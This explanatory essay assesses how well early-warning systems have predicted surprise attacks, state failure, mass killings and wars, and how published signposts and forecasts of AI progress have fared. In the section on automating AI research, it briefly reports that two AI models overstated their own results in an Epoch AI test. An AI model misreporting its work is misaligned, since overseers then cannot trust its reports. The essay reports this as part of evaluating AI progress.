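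In 2016 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, reported that US agencies did not systematically evaluate structured techniques of this kind. In a small pilot review, they found that intelligence papers written with such techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than other papers. That helps analysts as committed to one theory as Zeira's were, but RAND did not establish that the forecasts were more accurate.

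The nearest good experiment tested a related method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) trained some of 50 intelligence analysts to use it, then gave all 50 the same probability problem. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Averaging several analysts' answers and correcting them statistically improved accuracy substantially. The task used made-up evidence with known probabilities, so it left out the deception and missing information that analysts faced in 1973.

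Historical studies cover those conditions but draw on few cases. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared intelligence successes and failures and found that general warnings were common before attacks but rarely prevented them. Governments acted when they had precise intelligence about a particular attack and already took the threat seriously. In 1973 Israel had precise intelligence only on the night before the attack. Ukraine's government had unusually specific warnings for weeks but did not order a general mobilisation until the day Russia invaded.

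## Risk lists for state failure and mass killing

The conditions in which states break down from within are mostly public knowledge, unlike an army's preparations for an attack. They include poverty, the treatment of minorities and wars in neighboring countries. These conditions change slowly, so a list built from them can identify which countries are in danger but is less able to predict when a war, coup or massacre will begin.

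### The Task Force's four variables

In 1994, at the request of Vice President Al Gore, the CIA began paying a group of academics to find out why states fail. The group called itself the State Failure Task Force and later the Political Instability Task Force. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes its best-known model. The paper defines instability broadly, to include civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, genocides, the collapse of central government and sharp turns from democracy to dictatorship. By that definition, 141 episodes began between 1955 and 2003, a base rate of 1.9% per country per year.

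The researchers tried a large number of variables and kept four:

- the type of government, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
- infant mortality compared with the world average
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries
- official discrimination against at least one minority

Government type mattered most. Countries with competitive elections but rival factions that treated politics as winner-take-all had about 37 times the odds of instability that otherwise similar full autocracies had. Countries at the 75th percentile for infant mortality had nearly seven times the odds of those at the 25th.

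Because instability is rare, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed a method that medical researchers use to study rare diseases. They matched each country that became unstable with three stable countries, chosen at random from the same region and year, and compared their data from two years earlier. For an African country that became unstable in 1969, they compared its 1967 figures with those of three African countries that stayed stable from 1965 to 1971. The sample had 117 onsets of instability and 351 stable cases. They set the threshold so that the model was about equally accurate on both groups, and it correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the stable cases.

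### What 80% means when failures are rare

Onsets made up one in four cases in that sample, but about one in 60 in the real world. Goldstone and colleagues also ran the model on every eligible country from 1995 to 2004, counting each country in the top fifth of the ranking as an alarm. The difference between the two tests is large.

| | Matched sample | All countries, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Onsets | 117 | 21 |
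| Quiet cases | 351 | 1,225 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 86% |
| False-alarm rate | 18% | 19% |
| Hits and false alarms | 94 and 64 | 18 and 233 |
| Chance of instability after an alarm | 59% | 7% |
| Chance of instability without an alarm | 7% | 0.3% |

The model was as accurate on the whole world as on the sample, but 93% of its alarms were false. It classified 81% of all cases correctly, while a model that never gave an alarm would have classified 98% correctly. At one point Goldstone and colleagues describe their false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-crisis cases that set off an alarm, as if it were the share of alarms that were false.

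The alarms were still informative. An alarm multiplied the odds of instability by about 4.5, and a country without one had only a 0.3% chance of instability, so the model was very good at identifying safe countries.

The same kind of sample had caused a more serious error in the Task Force's reports of the 1990s, which gave probabilities for individual countries. King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, showed that these were far too high, because the Task Force had calculated them as if failures were as common in the world as in its sample. The correction works on the odds, which are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure:

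true odds = reported odds × (odds of failure in the world / odds of failure in the sample)

The sample has three quiet cases for each failure, so the odds of failure in it are 1/3, compared with about 1/60 in the world. The correction therefore divides the reported odds by about 20. The corrected figures that King (2005) gives for Brazil and Somalia in *State Failure*, and the one that King and Zeng give for the alarm threshold, all fit this rule.

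| | Reported probability | Reported odds | Odds divided by 20 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 72% | 2.57 | 0.13 | 11% |
| Somalia | 45% | 0.82 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Alarm threshold | 25% | 0.33 | 0.017 | 1.6% |

An official who read that Brazil had a 72% chance of failing would have expected a crisis. With an 11% chance, Brazil was still several times more likely to fail than an average country, but it would probably not fail. Goldstone and colleagues list no episode of instability in Brazil between 1965 and 2003.

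The correction divides every country's odds by the same number, so it leaves the ranking unchanged but changes what the threshold means. Giving an alarm at a probability of 1.6% makes sense only if a missed failure is about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. King and Zeng point out that people living in the countries at risk might consider even 60 too low. If a miss is that much worse, the 2010 model's 13 false alarms for each hit were well worth accepting. They would not be if every alarm led to an expensive response, such as evacuating an embassy.

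### How well the model has lasted

The 93% also overstates how often the model was wrong, because a forecast counted as right only if instability began exactly two years after the data. An alarm counted as false even if the country broke down a year later. The top tenth of the ranking contained 14 of the 21 onsets, a chance of about 11% per country per year. For a country that stayed in the top tenth, the chance would be about 45% over five years and 70% over ten. Goldstone and colleagues reached almost the same figures by a separate method.

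Such a country is clearly in trouble, but the model gives little idea of when the trouble will come. When Goldstone and colleagues used data from four years before each onset instead of two, accuracy fell only to 75%, which shows that the indicators measure a lasting weakness.

The test on 1995 to 2004 was only partly out-of-sample. For each year, the researchers estimated the model's weights from earlier data alone, as a forecaster at the time would have had to, but they had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003. They later added four onsets that had played no part in that choice. The model had placed three of them in its top fifth, which is a good result but based on very few cases.

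*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's accuracy varied a great deal over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used to test the model, and was relatively poor afterwards. The paper also found that the Arab uprisings of 2011, which struck autocracies, did not fully explain the decline. The causes of instability had probably changed, which would make any list whose weights come from past cases less reliable.

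Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, cut the list to government type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last episode. They scored their models by the share of alarms that were right, averaged over thresholds from strict to lax. This average was 0.108 for a one-year horizon and 0.115 for two years, so about one alarm in nine was right on average. They also tested their models on years left out of the fitting, and suspected that some earlier models had fitted the past too closely.

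### The Failed States Index before the Arab uprisings

The most widely seen ranking of fragile states comes from the Fund for Peace, a Washington organisation. *The Failed States Index 2011* (2011) scored 177 countries on twelve indicators, such as group grievances, public services and refugees. Each indicator counts for up to 10 points, and a higher total means more pressure on the state. The organisation, which has since renamed the ranking the Fragile States Index, uses software to search millions of documents, and its staff review the results. The twelve indicators count equally, although nobody had shown that they were equally good at predicting failure.

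The 2011 edition appeared in June but used data only up to December 2010, so it shows how the countries looked just before the uprisings. Tunisia is a partial exception, because its protests began on 17 December.

| Country | Score in 2010 edition | Score in 2011 edition | Rank in 2011 edition (1 = worst) | What happened in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 87.6 | 86.8 | 45 | President resigned in February |
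| Syria | 87.9 | 85.9 | 48 | Protests from March, then civil war |
| Tunisia | 67.5 | 70.1 | 108 | President fled in January |
| Libya | 69.1 | 68.7 | 111 | Civil war from February |

The 2010 edition had placed Syria 48th and Egypt 49th (Ibrahim, 2010, *Egypt ranks 49 on failed states index*). Egypt had been 43rd the year before, so the index showed it becoming safer. By 2011 the scores of Egypt, Libya and Syria had all improved again. All four countries were among the 89 in the "warning" category, which covered about half the index. None was among the 35 in the higher-risk "alert" category.

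Libya was the worst error. The index gave it the same score as Malaysia, and within months Libya had a civil war and foreign air strikes. Tunisia's low ranking is easier to defend, because the list is meant to identify states at risk of failure, and Tunisia's state survived the revolution that removed its dictator. The police, courts and ministries kept working, and the country held free elections that October.

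The index did react once the violence had started. According to a summary of the next edition on ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service, Libya had the largest one-year worsening in the index's history and Syria the fourth-largest. In the Fund for Peace's *The Failed States Index Rankings 2013* (2013), Syria had risen to 21st and Libya to 54th. These changes are unsurprising because refugees and human rights abuses are among the twelve indicators, and a civil war produces both. The index partly measures the effects of failure, so its high scores for countries such as Somalia are accurate but come too late to be a warning.

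### Whether a risk ranking is a prediction

The Fund for Peace addressed the index's failure to predict these events in its 2011 report. Nate Haken, who directed the index's data and analysis, wrote that it "did not predict this and nor does it try". He argued that it measures pressures on states and indicates little about the probability of protest or regime change at any particular time.

This is partly fair, because a country ranked 111th can have a civil war without proving the ranking wrong. But the same report presents the index as a tool for early warning of conflict and describes the reasons for state failure as "complex but not unpredictable". If readers are meant to use the index to decide where to act, countries near the top should break down more often than countries near the bottom. That can be tested even if the index doesn't claim to predict when a country will break down.

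The Task Force model passes this test. Of the 21 onsets from 1995 to 2004, 14 were in the top tenth of its ranking, four in the next tenth and three in the middle of the list. None was in the bottom two fifths.

The Failed States Index did much worse in 2011. Yemen and Bahrain also had uprisings that year, and the index had placed them 13th and 129th. The average rank of all six countries was 76, compared with 89 for all countries on the index. Six countries drawn at random would rank at least that high on average about one time in four. This is only one wave of events in one region, and a proper test would count breakdowns over many years, leaving out countries that had already failed. The index would probably do better on that test, because poor countries with weak governments fill its upper half and most civil wars start in such countries. But ranking countries by infant mortality might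 work as well.

### The Early Warning Project's top 30

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run the Early Warning Project, which ranks about 160 countries by their risk of a new mass killing. It defines a mass killing as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group within a year by a government or another armed group inside the country. Jay Ulfelder, a former research director of the Task Force, helped design the statistical method. A computer calculates the weight of each variable, and much of the weight goes to conditions such as population size, infant mortality and a past record of mass killing. Most of Stanton's stages of genocide, such as dehumanization, lack yearly data for every country, so the project cannot test them directly.

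According to the project, about two-thirds of the countries that later had a new mass killing were in the top 30 of its ranking. The figure comes from fitting the model to earlier years and testing it on later ones. This is better evidence than a test on the same years used to fit the model, but weaker evidence than the track record of the lists as published.

It also does not show how many of the 30 countries had no mass killing, but that can be estimated. A new mass killing begins in roughly 1% of countries each year, or about three among 160 countries over the project's two-year horizon. If two of those three were on the list, the other 28 listed countries had no new mass killing.

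| | New mass killing within two years | None |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Below the top 30 | 1 | 129 |

About 93% of alarms are therefore false, the same share as for the Task Force model. The false-alarm rate is 18%, and a place on the list multiplies the odds of a mass killing by about 3.7. A listed country has a risk of about 7%, roughly nine times that of an unlisted one. The list is useful to a museum that wants diplomats to look harder at 30 countries, but treating each listing as a forecast of mass killing would usually be wrong.

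The best-known success is Myanmar, which topped the project's first public ranking in 2015. In August 2017 its army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and Doctors Without Borders estimated that at least 6,700 of them died violently in the first month. But Myanmar was a fairly easy country to pick, because its army had been killing civilians from ethnic minorities for decades. The project's method is designed to rank such countries high, and it is much more likely to miss a country without that history.

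### ViEWS and the rule that nothing changes

The newest systems forecast violence month by month. ViEWS, run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has published monthly forecasts since 2018, first for Africa and later for the whole world. The forecasts extend up to three years ahead and cover countries and squares of land about 55 kilometres wide. Early versions of ViEWS had an AUC above 0.9 for predicting whether an African country would have armed conflict in a given month, much better than most of the financial indicators.

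But this score includes countries that are already at war, and wars usually continue. Suppose that 15 of 50 countries have fighting this month. Next month it continues in 13 of them, stops in two and breaks out in two others. Predicting no change would correctly identify 13 of the 15 countries with fighting next month, a hit rate of 87%, with a false-alarm rate of only 6%. Yet it would miss both new outbreaks, because this rule can never predict one. A sophisticated model that scores a little higher overall may get nearly all of its score from the same easy cases.

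The ViEWS team uses the simple rule of predicting no change as a benchmark in its forecasting competitions. In one competition, researchers had to forecast changes in the number of deaths in African countries from October 2020 to March 2021, before the outcome was known. The rule was hard to beat because the level of violence in most places barely changes from month to month. The organisers found that a combination of all the entries was more accurate than the average entry. That is a reason to combine models, but the average entry is easier to beat than the rule.

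The forecasts in a second competition, which the team described in the *Journal of Peace Research* in 2025, covered July 2024 to June 2025. Entrants had to give a probability for every possible number of deaths instead of a single estimate. One benchmark, which the organisers named "conflictology", assumes that each coming month will resemble one of the previous twelve. It therefore gives some weight to any recent sudden changes, and a model has to add something to recent history to beat it.

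Public forecasts also mostly predict that existing wars will continue. The ViEWS outlook for 2026 ranked Ukraine, Israel and the Palestinian territories, and Sudan highest for expected deaths. All were already at war, so anyone with the previous year's figures could have named them. The expected number of deaths is more useful than the ranking because aid agencies can plan with it.

Warnings would be most useful for new outbreaks of violence. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who run a site called Conflict Forecast, call predicting outbreaks in previously peaceful countries "the hard problem". A country's history of violence is the best single predictor of more violence, but it doesn't help predict violence in a country with no such history. Mueller and Rauh therefore use the changing topics of millions of newspaper articles, which contain some information about rising tension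 before anybody has died. They find that the text helps most in previously peaceful countries, though forecasts there remain much less accurate than for countries with recent violence.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that accuracy declined in both the Task Force model and a 2013 model of armed conflict by a team under Håvard Hegre, who went on to lead ViEWS. ViEWS is updated monthly, which gives it a better chance of detecting changes in the causes of conflict. But outbreaks in peaceful countries are so rare that it may take many years to learn whether ViEWS has become any better at predicting them.

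## Published signposts for AI progress and AI risk

A *signpost* is an observation named in advance as evidence for which of several futures is unfolding. Since 2021, several groups have published signposts for how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous it is becoming. AI has changed so quickly that anyone can already check most of them, unlike the ViEWS forecasts of new wars.

The events these signs are meant to precede, such as AI that can do nearly all human work, have not happened, so no one can yet calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. A scorer can still count how many signs have appeared and check whether they came on time and in the expected order.

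### Canaries for human-level AI

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because gas overcame the birds before it harmed people. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to find similar early signs for AI. Once somebody has chosen an event to warn about, the method has three steps:

1. Experts name the milestones on the way to the event.
2. Experts draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on one allows progress on the other.
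3. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows become the canaries, along with any that block the only route to an important one.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that performs as well as an average adult on the cognitive skills needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had already asked 25 experts, in fields including computer science and neuroscience, what kept machine learning from reaching that level. This was a sensible question, because researchers are better at judging the limits of their own methods than at predicting when a distant event will happen. The experts' answers produced 34 milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, without a group of experts, and called the map "far from definitive".

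The table covers their three canaries and some of the milestones that are easier to judge.

| Milestone | Reached by late 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding and disentanglement, or splitting an input into reusable parts (canary) | Unclear | There is no agreed test of how a network represents its inputs |
| Flexible memory (canary) | Partly | Models can save and reread notes, but using a model does not normally change its network |
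| Positing unobservables, such as other people's intentions (canary) | Probably | Models routinely reason about intentions and hidden causes |
| Grammar, reading comprehension, questions about images | Yes | Ordinary chatbots can do all three |
| Mathematical reasoning | Yes | AI has solved famous open problems |
| Estimating uncertainty | Partly | Some leading models usually guess when they do not know |
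| Continual learning | Probably not | Developers still update models mainly by retraining them |
| Interpretability | No | Researchers cannot fully explain how a large network works |

AI has progressed much faster in mathematics than experts expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that month to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

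AI models differ widely in how well they estimate uncertainty. Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that an interpretability team at Anthropic was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely.

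Cremer and Whittlestone's map of how AI capabilities depend on one another is hard to test. They thought that variable binding underpinned both grammar and mathematics. If they were right, models must have acquired it some years ago, but nobody raised an alarm, because it is part of a network's internal workings and a warning sign is only useful if people can see it. Flexible memory is easier to observe, and on the map, analogical reasoning depends on it. Models now handle many analogies although their memory is still limited, so that dependency was probably wrong, or at least too strong.

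Cremer and Whittlestone accepted that only tracking the predictions could show how accurate their method was. They also favoured a low threshold for naming a canary, because they thought wasted monitoring would do less harm than a missed warning. Anne Krueger defended the IMF's currency models with the same argument.

### Newman's signs of a fast timeline

In January 2025 the software entrepreneur Steve Newman published the essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which describes a slow and a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and lists signs that would distinguish them. He defined AGI as AI that could cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, AI has had no earth-shaking effect by 2035. On the fast path, AGI arrives in about four years at the earliest, and there should be major progress on many of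 the signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

| Sign of the fast path | By late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving | Clear | Near-perfect scores on very hard mathematics |
| AI learns tasks with no single right answer | Partial | Large gains on freelance work, but most projects still fail |
| AI does work that does not fit in a chat window | Clear | Agents operate computers and run long projects |
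| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to fool | Unclear | Results differ greatly between models |
| People widely use agents | Partial | Common in software, less so elsewhere |
| People give AI longer tasks | Clear | Research teams run agents for days |
| Use spreads beyond enthusiasts | Partial | Use is wide but often occasional |
| A larger model brings a broad advance | Late | It probably came in 2026, not 2025 |
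| Data-centre spending grows geometrically | Clear | The largest companies' plans at least doubled in a year |
| At least one major breakthrough a year | Unclear | Companies keep their methods secret |

The biggest change was in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best score on its hardest part, Tier 4, was about 5% at launch in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

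But this score only weakly separates the two scenarios. In Newman's slow scenario, AI also produces ever more impressive results on FrontierMath, because the benchmark's problems have clear answers that a computer can check, but this progress does not carry over to messier work. A high mathematics score therefore has a likelihood ratio only modestly above 1.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. That would be very surprising on the slow path. Even so, the model failed on most projects, and two other leading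 models scored only about 21%.

The length of the tasks that AI can finish has also grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks by how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length was doubling every 3.5 months among recent models, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

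Adoption is the weakest part of the case for the fast path. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Newman had written that slow adoption need not count against the fast path if its causes, such as regulation, did not also slow AI development. That exception is reasonable, but it means the adoption signs can support the fast path much more easily than they can count against it.

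Four of the ten signs are clear, which falls short of "more or less all". The evidence still fits the fast scenario better, because agents in the slow one struggle until well past 2030. Newman considered AI's effect on AI research the most important sign, but left it off his public list because he doubted outsiders could see it.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts dates and numbers on such a fast path. In this scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

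*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It assigns each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The scenario had the leading company's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, taking about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

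The overall result depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping the predictions by topic first, so that computing power counts once instead of seven times, lowers the result to between 58% and 66%, which the forecasters summarised as roughly 65%. They preferred this method because they were more sure of how computing power would grow than of what AI would be able to do with it. The choice lowered their own grade, so it was probably not self-serving.

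The scenario put the jump from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the jump would fall between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The revised forecast was mid-2028 to mid-2030, to allow for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff.

Individual predictions varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
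- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The scenario had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors put the real lead at zero to two months.
- The length of coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace in the authors' model but 0.66 times the pace in the graph they had published, because the graph contained an error.

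Most of the qualitative predictions were also correct, including the prediction that coding agents would spread through companies while remaining unreliable. Some were easy to get right, and the authors admitted that their description of how companies train a model to follow written principles was already true when they published it.

The grade has risen since then. A note added to the grading in July put the pace nearer 75%, and Todd gave a range of 70% to 90% in October. Revenue was far ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

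In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI caused around 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, the same team had judged this indicator to be behind schedule.

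They now all thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. But even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. The model may be wrong, but so may the observation. METR had written that it would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one, so their new forecast relied heavily on a very uncertain number.

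### Forecasts one year ahead

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, which explains AI trends to the public, invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were unusually confident in rapid progress.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
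|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

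The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks but much worse on other questions, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19 billion.

The forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill, but the largest error was on biological and similar weapons, the most dangerous subject. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give people without specialist training useful help with weapons.

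People who forecast further ahead were mostly too cautious. Todd, who had a better record than most, predicted in August 2025 that the top FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026. The score reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, chosen for their record on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

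The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has a longer record. Each edition ends with predictions for the next 12 months, which the next edition grades. Of 69 predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count for half.

Whether 48% is good depends on how likely the events were. The report argues that it mostly predicts unusual events, which seems right for predictions such as a specific merger collapsing. But it gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much better than chance it did. The report also grades its own predictions, though it publishes a reason for each verdict and leaves the original wording unchanged.

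The predictions from 2025 did worst, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. If the true hit rate were still 53%, as in earlier years, two or fewer hits in ten would happen about 4% of the time. Counting partial hits as half, predictions about products and companies scored 75%, while those about geopolitics and investment scored 38% each, though each of the weaker groups has only four predictions.

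Most of the missed predictions were too early. In 2018 the forecasters predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. This had happened by 2022, but not within the year. They counted the prediction as a miss, unlike people who defend a failed crisis alarm by pointing out that the crisis came eventually.

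### Whether AI that writes code speeds up research

AI 2027 predicts, as many forecasters do, that once AI writes most of the code at a leading company, it will soon speed up AI research as a whole. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, so the prediction could be checked.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) describes Google DeepMind's report that AI wrote most of the lab's production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. The lab's internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate, and 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, though the lab credited this to more computing power and investment. Seven weeks later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026)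 reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the October report gives more detail.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could, by themselves, invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method.

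The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR spent 11 weeks there reading internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of the question so far. Its main calculation, as Brinsa (2026) describes it in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, is that scores on an index combining many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Random error in the scores gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are give a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

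METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the increase. It was much less sure how much came from AI, and the 80% is its subjective estimate for October 2026. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

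Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why a twofold speed-up requires far more than fast coding. Progress comes partly from computing power and partly from better algorithms. If a share *s* of normal progress comes from algorithms and the growth of computing power stays the same, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve *m* times as fast, where

*m* = 1 + 1/*s*

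With *s* between a half and two thirds, *m* is between 2.5 and 3. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of *m*. Cotra used a slightly wider range for *m*, two to three, and so estimated a factor of four to nine. She thought the figure by October might be nearer ten, because the easiest ideas run out faster when research speeds up.

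In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as fast, which seems to support her estimate, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, many programmers refused to work without AI, so METR (2026) considered the results unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup. In a later survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

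These findings can all be true. AI may still be poor at inventing new methods alone but greatly help people who have ideas to test. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. A lab that is short of ideas or computing power would gain much less from faster coding, which might explain the difference from Google.

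The claimed order therefore fits Anthropic, but in October it did not yet fit Google. Even at Anthropic the timing is uncertain. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. AI coding is probably necessary for a large speed-up, but "soon" sets no deadline by which Google's case would disprove the claim.

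### Danger thresholds

AI companies also publish thresholds for their own models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, name abilities that would make a model dangerous and commit the companies to safeguards for any model that has those abilities.

| Threshold | Company's verdict | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: helping people with basic training make known biological or similar weapons | Could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Release with tighter security and filters |
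| OpenAI: "High" risk in biology | Reached by ChatGPT agent as a precaution, July 2025 | Release with extra safeguards |
| OpenAI: "High" risk in cybersecurity | Reached by GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, February 2026 | Release with limits on risky uses |
| OpenAI: "Critical" risk in cybersecurity | Reached by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, by December 2026 | Release with safeguards |
| Anthropic: helping make novel biological or chemical weapons | Not reached by Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | No extra safeguards required |
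| Anthropic: AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Not declared, but "may imminently meet" it | Still open |

All four declared crossings led to added safeguards, and none stopped a release. The policies were meant to work this way if the safeguards are effective, but this outcome makes a crossing a weak signal to the public that anything has changed. Anthropic imposed its strongest restriction in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, although its policy did not require this.

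An outside body has tested at least one of the verdicts. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and no defenders. The institute considered this consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

Companies have changed their rules several times shortly before a threshold became relevant. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. The AI Digest's forecasters had put the chance of a "High" rating for persuasion at 40%, and the removal made that question impossible to grade. The same revision moved help for experts developing novel biological threats from "High" to "Critical". Help for people with only basic training stayed under "High", and OpenAI applied that rating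 three months later, so the revision did not prevent it.

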